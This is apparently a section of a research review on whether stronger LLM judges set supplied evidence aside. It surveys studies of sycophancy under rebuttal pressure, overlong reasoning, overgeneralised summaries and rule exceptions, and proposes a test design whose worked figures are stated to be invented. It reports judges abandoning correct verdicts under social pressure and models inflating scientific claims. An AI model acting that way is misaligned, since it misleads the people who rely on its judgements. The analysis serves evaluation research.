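Most model judges give one verdict and stop, but a judge that hears appeals against moderation decisions might face rebuttals. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested how nine frontier judges respond to rebuttals on tasks such as labelling text as toxic or AI-written. After its first verdict, each judge faced up to ten rounds of pressure, including mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, or a made-up report that three independent reviewers disagreed. In one condition, another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.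 The table gives the average share of verdicts that the judges kept.

| Comparison | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% → 78.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet → Claude 4.6 Opus | 51.1% → 51.2% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 42.2% → 69.7% → 59.1% |
| Grok-4.1, reasoning off → on | 64.6% → 81.2% |

The larger Claude and Gemini models were about as steady as the smaller ones. These rates are lower than a judge would show in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases.

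When judges changed their verdicts under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes were for the worse. The researchers conclude that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. But a judge that was right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and changed its verdicts at random would also make 60% of its changes for the worse. The result shows that the pressure didn't improve the verdicts, but it is weak evidence that judges gave in more readily when they were right.

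*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) is the best recent test of whether models follow the documents or try to please someone. Nine current models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, estimated account balances for an auditor. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, but the audit team expected $1,950,000. Management attributed the difference to payment plans with two customers, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one plan, so the evidence supported $1,400,000. After the model gave its estimate, someone called it too high or too low without offering new evidence.

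None of the nine models lowered its estimate significantly when the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure. Two of the three open-weight models did when the partner in charge of the audit asked, but none of the six commercial models did. When models did change their estimates, they mostly raised them, which is the more cautious direction, and mostly for a partner or colleague. A tendency to please can't fully explain this, since it should lower estimates as readily as it raises them. The models seem to have distinguished requests that auditing norms warn against from those the norms leave open.

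Wang also had the client hint at a job for the auditor. Most models reported the matter to a more senior person, and they gave in less often than before. To test whether the hint itself mattered, Wang included a version with an irrelevant remark of similar length about moving offices. The stakes experiment had no control of this kind.

### Whether sycophancy grows with capability

In an early study from 2023, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). If that trend had continued, sycophancy would be a natural explanation for stronger judges that neglect evidence in favour of what somebody wants.

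Most later work finds no such trend, or the opposite one. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion about the answer. They calculated:

sycophancy rate = right answers that became wrong after a wrong opinion ÷ all answers that were right without an opinion

This rate fell as models got larger. In most model families, larger models were also more likely to adopt the user's answer when it was right and their own had been wrong, which is how a judge should treat useful evidence. But when the user's opinion and the model's first answer were both wrong, larger models were no better at finding the right answer.

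The wording of the opinion mattered a lot. When the opinion was wrong, phrasing it as "We think the answer is X", which presents it as shared with the model, lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points. Saying that the response was for a very important project, or that the user was just curious, made little difference. This is some reason to doubt that high stakes alone would change a judge's verdicts much, although the stakes Seo and colleagues described were for the user, not another model.

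There are fewer results on judging itself. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) scored fantasy characters with small models that process both images and text, and found that sycophancy fell as model size increased, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size. This correlation is very strong, but it is based on only a few small models.

Results from other measures are more mixed. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. Llama 3.3 70B was the least sensitive model tested, but sensitivity varied widely among smaller models of similar size. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, however, Llama 3.3 70B was the most easily persuaded model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how much 102 models agreed with and flattered people, and found no significant trend by release date since 2024.

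Sycophancy therefore does cause bad verdicts, but it doesn't explain well a tendency that supposedly grows with capability. These experiments mostly used blunt pressure, which strong models may recognise as a test or attempted manipulation. A trend could still exist in very large judges under subtle pressure, such as a prompt that reveals which company is paying for the evaluation.

### Letting the judge reason before its verdict

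Overreasoning would be a different kind of failure, in which reasoning longer makes a judge's verdict worse. To test for it, researchers have to vary how much the same judge reasons.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges with their "thinking" mode on and off. The judges picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a benchmark with four parts: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four parts.

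| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% | 10.3 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 79.1% | 89.7% | 10.6 |

If overreasoning grew with capability, the gain should shrink as judges get stronger, but here it stayed almost the same. The judges cover only a narrow range, though, and even the largest is far smaller than a frontier model.

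Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to sway. When the researchers told it that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, its verdicts were consistent 91.8% of the time with thinking and 86.6% without. When they padded the worse response with extra words, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. In *Jagged Judges*, the reasoning version of Grok-4.1 similarly kept more of its verdicts than the version without reasoning, and the three steadiest judges were the three that reasoned. Consistency doesn't show that a judge follows the evidence, since a stubborn judge would score equally well, but Jayarao and colleagues also found higher accuracy with thinking.

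Safety was an exception. With a detailed list of criteria and no thinking, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% on safety, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no list. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 84.5% with the list and 71.7% with thinking. The smallest judge did worse with the list, perhaps because it couldn't apply the criteria. A list of criteria can therefore help a judge more than thinking does, but the main results don't include a judge with both. Testing that combination would be closer to a test of the claim, because it would show whether thinking leads a judge to depart from the list.

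Judges can override evidence without long reasoning. Xu's judges ruled against evidence they could quote even with their reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum where possible. The effect of reasoning also varies. In the swapped-reference study, reasoning mostly made GPT-4o less faithful, but the models trained to reason were the most faithful of all.

### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the controlled condition, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the natural condition, they collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

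One task asks how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange, but surrounds the question with irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with more. In the natural condition with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and tried to use them.

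The controlled results are better evidence than the natural ones that longer reasoning causes the errors. In the natural condition, a model may write more because it is already confused, and then cutting its reasoning short wouldn't help. DeepSeek-R1's steep fall appeared only in the natural condition.

A model that keeps using an irrelevant probability relies on too much of the supplied material. This is almost the reverse of the failure in the claim, where a judge that passes the loan assistant relies on too little. Using irrelevant material could still harm a judge, for example if a long transcript contained many figures unrelated to the fee.

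A second experiment comes closer. Gema and colleagues rewrote simple questions to look like famous puzzles. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Because the question resembled the birthday paradox, the models applied that puzzle's complicated solution, and Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Adding more distractions made the models more accurate, especially OpenAI's o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. As in abstraction, the models applied a familiar general pattern instead of answering the particular question, and longer reasoning gave some of them more opportunity to do so.

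In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without examples, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to give less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Adding examples of other students' habits and actual grades to the prompt corrected this shift, and the model focused on study hours however long it reasoned. If longer reasoning generally led models away from evidence, the examples should have lost their influence too.

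These failures also differ from those seen in larger models. Gema and colleagues tested tasks from an earlier competition on which larger models had done worse, and longer reasoning did little harm there. Accuracy also stayed high on ordinary arithmetic problems. A judge could therefore get worse with increased size but not with longer reasoning, or the reverse.

Training removed the problem in at least one case. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained audio model's performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning steps, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for unnecessary thought raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Neither this study nor Gema and colleagues' tested judges, so the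 idea that judges overreason about evidence they have read correctly is still mostly an inference from other tasks.

### Reasoning that the judge reads

A judge may also read the reasoning of the model it is judging. That reasoning is supplied evidence, so its effects shouldn't count as overreasoning by the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether an answer was correct, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. The judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning of their own.

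Qwen3-8B answered one set of factual questions, and only 23.2% of its answers were right. The table shows the judges' two kinds of error as percentages of all answers. In each cell, the first number is for the answer alone and the second for the answer with its reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 → 65.8 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 → 61.8 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
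| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 → 70.8 | 2.4 → 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.6 → 57.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 → 22.0 | 2.6 → 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6 → 18.0 | 2.0 → 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0 → 5.8 | 2.2 → 10.2 |

The four weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer, probably because they could find mistakes in the reasoning. But they also rejected more right answers, with Claude's rejection rate for right answers rising from about 10% to 44%. The judges' task was to assess only the answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is faulty.

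When DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to accept an answer after reading the reasoning behind it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looked plausible even when the answer was wrong. So a stronger judge can use weak reasoning as evidence of a mistake, but may lose that advantage when the model it is judging is also strong.

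They then added four true but irrelevant statements to the beginning of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, down from 48.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0%, down from 24.4%, so it rejected nearly every right answer. Qwen3-8B still accepted 61.0%, down from 91.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate hardly changed.

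In this test, two strong judges strayed further from the question they had to answer than some weaker judges did. They may have treated wandering reasoning as a sign that a model is unreliable, which is a sensible rule in general but gives wrong verdicts here. The judges gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether they followed this rule. The judges also gave too much weight to something in the supplied text, which is different from setting that text aside.

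## Comparisons of how older and newer models generalise from particular findings

A tendency to favour general rules (abstraction) could explain why a stronger judge sets evidence aside, as could sycophancy and overreasoning. Most of the evidence for this tendency comes from tasks other than judging. In the largest study, newer models mostly summarised scientific papers in broader terms than older models did, which suggests the tendency could grow from one generation to the next. But the study's main measure depends on verb tense, and in recent tests, models given a rule with a written exception usually applied the exception correctly.

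### How a finding becomes a general claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised the abstracts of 200 papers, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarised full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim about a paper's results:

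- A generic claim is in the present tense and describes a whole category, without a quantity such as "many" or "75%".
- A present-tense claim presents a result as true now, not just in the study.
- An action-guiding claim recommends doing something.

Suppose a paper reports that "the drug reduced pain in 40 patients" and the summary says "the drug reduces pain". The summary is generic because it omits the 40 patients and implies that the drug works for patients in general. It also changes the past tense, which described a finished trial, to the present. If it added that doctors should prescribe the drug, it would be action-guiding too.

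One abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified the doses and the patients' other treatments, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether a summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim, which may be true.

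### Older and newer models

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad claim. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Model | Ordinary request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
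| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which both have 70 billion parameters and received the same abstracts and request at the same settings. The count rose from 51 for the older model to 89 for the newer one. Some difference between the generations other than parameter count must explain that rise.

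The GPT comparison is less well controlled. The researchers tested the two older models through a programming interface, with the temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to 0.7. They tested the two newer ones through the ChatGPT website, where the temperature is unknown. This difference could have affected the results, since the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. ChatGPT-4.5 also went against the trend, making fewer broad claims than ChatGPT-4o.

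Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude doesn't share the tendency, because no version differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude's count rose from 19 to 40 across three versions, so it may be following the same trend from a lower starting point. Here too, the researchers switched from the programming interface to the website after testing the oldest version.

Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad claim by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and made fewer broad claims.

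The researchers also compared models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, that would mean about 68% of the models' did, which is a little over twice as many. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might well exaggerate more than they did.

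### Whether the coding counts ordinary English as an error

Peters and Chin-Yee also counted the summaries that made a broad claim when the original had made none. For the older models, they break this count down by type, and the total equals the number of changes from past to present tense for every model and request. With GPT-4 Turbo and the ordinary request, for example, both numbers are 41 out of 200. This is expected, because a generic claim is in the present tense by definition. In effect, the total counts summaries that used the present tense where the abstract had used only the past.

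The total also misses some changes that matter more. GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic claim in 51 summaries, ten more than the total, presumably because some abstracts already contained a present-tense claim and so counted as broad. The two older GPT models didn't introduce more generic claims when instructed to avoid inaccuracies. The count stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo, while changes of tense rose from 23 to 33 and from 41 to 47 respectively.

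Changing the tense may not mislead many readers. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee warns that it can make results seem more widely applicable than they are. But Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found no such effect when 101 members of the public read health headlines in three versions. Readers estimated that a treatment would work for 54.2% of the relevant group when the headline used "helps", 55.0% when it used "helped", and 50.0% when it used "helps some". Only "helps some" made a significant difference, which was small.

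A larger survey did find an effect of tense. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely scientific conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. The past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points overall, and by more among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to using abstracts as the standard. Grawitch argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, that discussion sections often generalise much further, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, the study detects departures from the original wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. This is a fair description of what the counts show, but a weaker defence of the models that were explicitly told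 not to introduce inaccuracies.

### Whether recent models still do this

There is little evidence on more recent models. Grawitch gave Peters and Chin-Yee's article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the study's three requests, and the models did not reliably produce the broad claims. Grawitch rightly calls this an anecdotal check, since it covers only one article.

The 2026 survey asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate conclusions rather than write summaries. Compared with laypeople, ChatGPT-5 rated generic conclusions 0.25 points higher for how widely they apply and 1.05 points higher for credibility. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. Rating how widely a conclusion applies is closer to judging than summarising is. However, these ratings had no correct answers, and the survey can't show a trend because it didn't include older models.

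Peters and colleagues also asked models and people how best to word a statistically significant finding of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. In one answer, it explained that hedging could dilute the message and make it harder for non-experts to interpret. Like people, DeepSeek mostly preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 may therefore use a broad claim for readability even when it can identify a study's limits.

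### Drawing a rule from examples

Experiments with artificial categories test abstraction more directly. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave language models examples that varied in shape and colour. For example, a prompt might label a red circle "dax", a red square "dax" and a blue square "wug", then ask about a blue circle. Colour alone accounts for all three labels, so a model that generalises by the simplest rule should answer "wug". A model that generalises by overall resemblance should favour neither label, because the blue circle matches the red circle in shape and the blue square in colour.

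The model with 70 billion parameters followed the rule more than the one with 7 billion, and the one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on resemblance. This clean comparison of sizes shows that larger models are more likely to look for a rule. But the rule came from the supplied examples and fitted all of them, so the models didn't set aside any evidence by following it.

Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, found something closer to the claim. They gave models the beginnings of sentences such as "Airplanes are" and "Airplanes with strong engines are", and scored how readily each model continued with "fast":

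score = log probability of "fast" − log probability of the likeliest next word

Mentioning strong engines ought to make "fast" a better continuation. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, scored the more specific phrase higher for 81.9% of category–feature pairs. A model with 6.9 billion parameters did so for 51.3%, and one with 32 billion for 49.7%, which is about chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models have memorised the general statement so well that the added detail no longer helps.

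Competition from other words may be a simpler explanation for the result. "Airplanes with strong engines are" can be followed by "powerful" or "loud" as well as "fast", and a larger model may have learned more of these alternatives. The models were also completing fragments without being told to use the details, whereas a judge is given a question to answer. Models of every size struggled when the context weakened the general statement, as broken engines would.

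Larger models do better when the examples show that a familiar rule no longer holds. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out altered rules of arithmetic, such as swapped addition and multiplication, from examples. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models learned nothing from the examples, while the 72-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% with 512 examples. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the same difference between small and large models on film reviews with flipped labels, in line with the earlier experiments.

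In one experiment, models that reason before answering did worse than models that don't at finding hidden exceptions to the usual rules of games. Jin, Luo and colleagues gave eight models records of games and asked for the rules (*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2025). Some rules were standard and others were unusual additions, such as an automatic win in blackjack for a three-card straight flush. Most models identified over 90% of the standard rules. On one unusual chess rule, models without reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

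The two groups differed in size as well as reasoning, though. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Jin and colleagues ran has 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, and two of the other three reasoning models were also small. The scores also don't show that the reasoning models fell back on the standard rules, since they could have proposed other wrong rules instead.

Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a simple model of how an error changes at each step of reasoning:

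new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here α is how well the step addresses what is still wrong, and γ is how much the model revises its answer. With γ at 0.5 and no noise, a step with α at 0.8 reduces the error to 60% of its previous size, while a step with α at −0.4 increases it to 120%. The equation describes how reasoning could go wrong on any hard problem, so it gives no particular reason to expect models to absorb exceptions into a rule.

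### Keeping a stated exception

A judge's instructions or evidence usually state the exceptions to a general rule, so the judge doesn't have to discover them. It can reasonably accept both the rule and an exception, as long as it doesn't apply the rule to the exception. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), models that had read that penguins don't fly still agreed that birds fly, as most people would.

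Models rarely made such mistakes in *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tested them on professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models kept to the default rule when an exception applied, and in 1.3% they applied an exception whose conditions weren't met. This is the imbalance we would expect from abstraction.

Exceptions to exceptions are harder for models to apply. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on spacecraft certification. In all seven errors, it denied a valid exemption, and it got those cases wrong in all ten repeats of each. A prompt that drew attention to the exemptions reduced the wrongful denials to four but led the model to grant 20 exemptions that didn't apply.

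In these errors, the models seem to apply a rule where its exception should apply. The complexity of the rule seems to matter more than a general tendency to ignore exceptions, since frontier models got all 43 cases right in a simpler set without such deep nesting. By April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, with no announced change of version. Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result because their company, Aethis, has built a rules engine for this kind of decision.

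A strong model can also make the opposite mistake and keep too many particulars. In *ABD* (2026), eleven frontier models wrote exceptions to a general rule that didn't fit every case. GPT-5.4's exceptions covered the fewest unnecessary cases, but its formulas were very long and often failed on new examples.

None of these tests compared smaller and larger models of one family on the same written exceptions. They show that frontier models can usually apply a written exception, but not whether they do so more or less reliably than weaker models.

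### What carries over to judging

As in the earlier experiment on text compression, the models had to leave details out when summarising, which a judge doesn't have to do. A judge is also given a question that indicates which details matter. A model that writes "the drug reduces pain" might still answer correctly if asked how many patients took part. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't ask such questions, so their study shows how models write about evidence but doesn't test how they use it to make decisions.

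The tendency could affect a judge that summarises before it rules. Suppose the trial report also states that the drug did nothing for patients with nerve damage, and the judge must decide whether a clinic misled one of these patients by promising relief. If the judge relied on its own summary, "the drug reduces pain", it would wrongly clear the clinic. The same could happen if one model wrote the summary and another judged from it, but the second model couldn't have set aside the finding about nerve damage because it never received it.

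The change of tense matters little for judging. The loan judge's remark that the assistant is "generally honest" is more like a generic claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee count new generic claims separately only for the older models. The rise in newer models could therefore be mostly changes in tense.

Newer models also differ from older ones in more than capability. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate models' answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise but complicated ones. Newer models would then write more broadly because their training rewarded readable, helpful prose, not because they reason better. This habit might then show in a judge's written explanation without affecting its verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

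## A test that would separate the explanations

No published experiment both compares several sizes of one model on the same cases and separates overrides from misreadings. The design proposed below does both, and varies the suspected causes one at a time. It combines published methods, but the results in its worked examples are invented.

### Cases with a record and a principle

Suppose a notice gives the day of the week a museum is closed. A visitor asks an assistant which day that is, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The notice is the record, and the judge is instructed to treat it as authoritative even if it looks unusual. The judge can also draw on a general principle, that museums usually close on Mondays. The notice agrees with this principle in half the cases and conflicts with it in the other half.

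| Closing day in the notice | Assistant's answer | Verdict from the notice | Verdict from the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Correct | Correct |
| Monday | Thursday | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Thursday | Thursday | Correct | Incorrect |
| Thursday | Monday | Incorrect | Correct |

Only the last two rows can reveal whether a judge overrides the evidence in favour of the principle. They require opposite verdicts, so a judge that passes everything or fails everything gets one of them wrong. The first two rows show how often the judge makes mistakes when the principle gives it no reason to. A full test would also need other kinds of record, such as contracts and timetables, because a habit specific to museums would be of little interest.

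The judge should answer only "correct" or "incorrect", because an override is hard to define on a finer scale. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), judges compared responses on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The judges' own scores on the criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 70% to 90% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. It would be difficult to tell from such verdicts what the judge had set aside.

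The test should use judges of at least three or four sizes from one model family, all with the same prompt and settings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters in this way. It analysed a series of MiniMax models separately, because successive releases can differ in much more than size.

### Checking whether the judge registered the record

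After the verdict, the judge receives the same notice in a new conversation and is asked which day the notice gives. This is a simpler version of Xu's recognition probe. A wrong verdict counts as an override if the judge names the right day, and as a misreading if it doesn't.

Suppose a small judge and a large judge each decide 200 conflict cases:

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases registered | 140 | 190 |
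| Overrides among them | 10 | 38 |
| Cases misread | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong verdicts among them | 30 | 5 |
| All wrong verdicts | 40 (20%) | 43 (21.5%) |

The judges make almost the same number of errors, but the small judge mostly misreads notices, whereas the large one mostly overrides them. The measure that shows this is:

override rate = overrides ÷ conflict cases the judge registered

It is 10/140, or 7%, for the small judge and 38/190, or 20%, for the large one. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of registered cases each judge needs:

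n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates. The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 1/14 and 1/5, n is about 107, which both judges exceed. Detecting the difference of 1.5 points in total errors would take about 11,500 cases per judge.

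Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, used the same two constants to calculate the smallest effect each of their measurements could detect. In 36 of 87 measurements, the effect they found was smaller than that. They rightly treat these results as uninformative, because a small estimate from a weak test isn't evidence that the effect is small.

Some wrong verdicts on registered cases will be slips, and the agreement cases show how many to expect. If the large judge gives the wrong verdict in 2% of the agreement cases it registered, about 18 of its 20 percentage points come from the conflict with the principle. As with Xu's probe, a right answer in the second conversation doesn't prove that the judge took in the day while deciding.

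### Comparing two judges on the same cases

The override rates of 7% for the small judge and 20% for the large one come from partly different cases, because the large judge registered many notices that the small one misread. Those notices may be longer or stranger, and a judge may be more likely to override them. Suppose both judges registered 135 of the notices, and the large judge registered another 55 that the small one misread. If the large judge overrode 10 of the 135 and 28 of the 55, its overall rate would be 20%. If the small judge also overrode 10 of the 135, its rate would be 7%, but the two judges would have overridden the notices they both registered equally often.

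The main comparison should therefore use only cases that both judges registered. Suppose that, of these 135 cases, the small judge overrode 10 and the large judge 27, including 6 that both overrode. That leaves 4 cases that only the small judge overrode and 21 that only the large judge did. McNemar's test uses only these 25 cases. If each judge were equally likely to be the one that overrode, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 would occur about once in 1,100 experiments.

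*When the Judge Changes* used this test on cases where both judges had given a readable verdict. It made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, and some would probably look significant by chance, so it applied Holm's correction. This requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/18 and relaxes the threshold slightly for each result after that. Only two differences remained significant, both between the Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the proposed test, the researcher should choose the main comparison in advance and correct for the others.

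Selecting cases by what the judges registered can distort the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues faced a similar problem when they excluded measurements in which a judge disagreed with itself too often, so they reported their results with and without the exclusion. The equivalent here is to also report overrides as a share of all 200 conflict cases, which gives 5% and 19%.

### What each explanation predicts

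A higher override rate in the large judge would support the claim but wouldn't explain it. To find the cause, the researcher changes one feature of the case or the prompt and keeps the rest the same.

| Explanation | Someone wants a particular verdict | More reasoning, same model | No principle applies | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Overrides follow that person's wish | No particular change | Overrides remain | Overrides remain |
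| Overreasoning | No particular change | Overrides increase | No particular change | No particular change |
| Abstraction | No particular change | No particular change | Overrides disappear | Overrides remain |
| Reliance on stored facts | No particular change | No particular change | Overrides remain | Overrides disappear |

The test for sycophancy uses three versions of the prompt. One mentions that the museum hopes its assistant will get a perfect score, another mentions that a journalist hopes to catch the assistant making mistakes, and the third contains an irrelevant remark of the same length. Compared with the third version, a sycophantic judge should wrongly pass more answers in the first and wrongly fail more in the second. If the judge is more lenient in both, sycophancy alone doesn't explain its errors.

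The test for overreasoning needs at least three reasoning budgets. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B questions about documents with invented names and numbers. Its accuracy was 87.7% with low reasoning effort, 89.9% with medium and 88.3% with high. Testing only two of these levels would not have shown that accuracy rose and then fell. Feuer and colleagues' results are weak evidence against overreasoning in judges, because DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts fitted its own scores on the criteria better with reasoning on than off. But the judge produced those scores itself, so the comparison doesn't test whether it followed supplied evidence.

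To test the abstraction explanation, the researcher can replace the closing day with a detail that has no usual value, such as the number of the room that holds lost property. A judge can't override that number by appealing to what museums generally do. For a tighter comparison, the researcher could invent a principle, such as "museums in this fictional province close on Wednesdays", and state it in only half of a set of otherwise identical prompts. "The assistant is generally honest", from the loan case, could be added to half of the prompts in the same way. This second version tests whether the judge misuses a principle it was given, but the claim is mainly about principles that judges supply for themselves, so both versions are worth running.

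These causes can combine. Longer reasoning might increase overrides only when a principle is available, because it gives the judge more time to think of the principle. The researcher should therefore also test each reasoning budget with and without a principle.

To account for the claim that more capable judges override the evidence more often, a proposed cause must have a larger effect on those judges. If removing the principle lowered the small judge's override rate from 7% to 3% and the large judge's from 20% to 4%, the gap between them would shrink from 13 points to 1, so the principle would account for most of it. If removing the principle instead lowered both rates by 3 points, abstraction would cause some overrides but wouldn't explain why the large judge has more.

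This comparison needs more data because it combines four rates. With these numbers, each judge would need about 160 registered cases with the principle and another 160 without it. A small judge that registers 70% of notices would need about 230 cases of each kind to reach 160 registered ones.

A statistical model can analyse all the changes together:

log odds of an override = case + judge + change + (judge × change)

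The "case" term accounts for some notices being more tempting to override than others. The last term measures whether a change, such as removing the principle, affects one judge more than another. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fitted a similar model to judges' verdicts, with changes such as swapping two answers or making the rubric stricter. They estimated the preferred answer from the judges' own responses and used the benchmarks' labels only to check the results. In the proposed test, the notice determines the right answer. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026) used a simpler regression with a term for each case, and its results closely matched those of McNemar's tests on the same 400 cases.

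### Separating a principle from a remembered fact

Suppose the researcher changes the notice to say that the Louvre, which closes on Tuesdays, closes on Thursdays. A judge relying on a stored fact would accept the answer "Tuesday", while a judge relying on the principle that museums close on Mondays would accept "Monday". The wrong answer the judge accepts therefore helps to separate the two explanations, even before the researcher changes any names.

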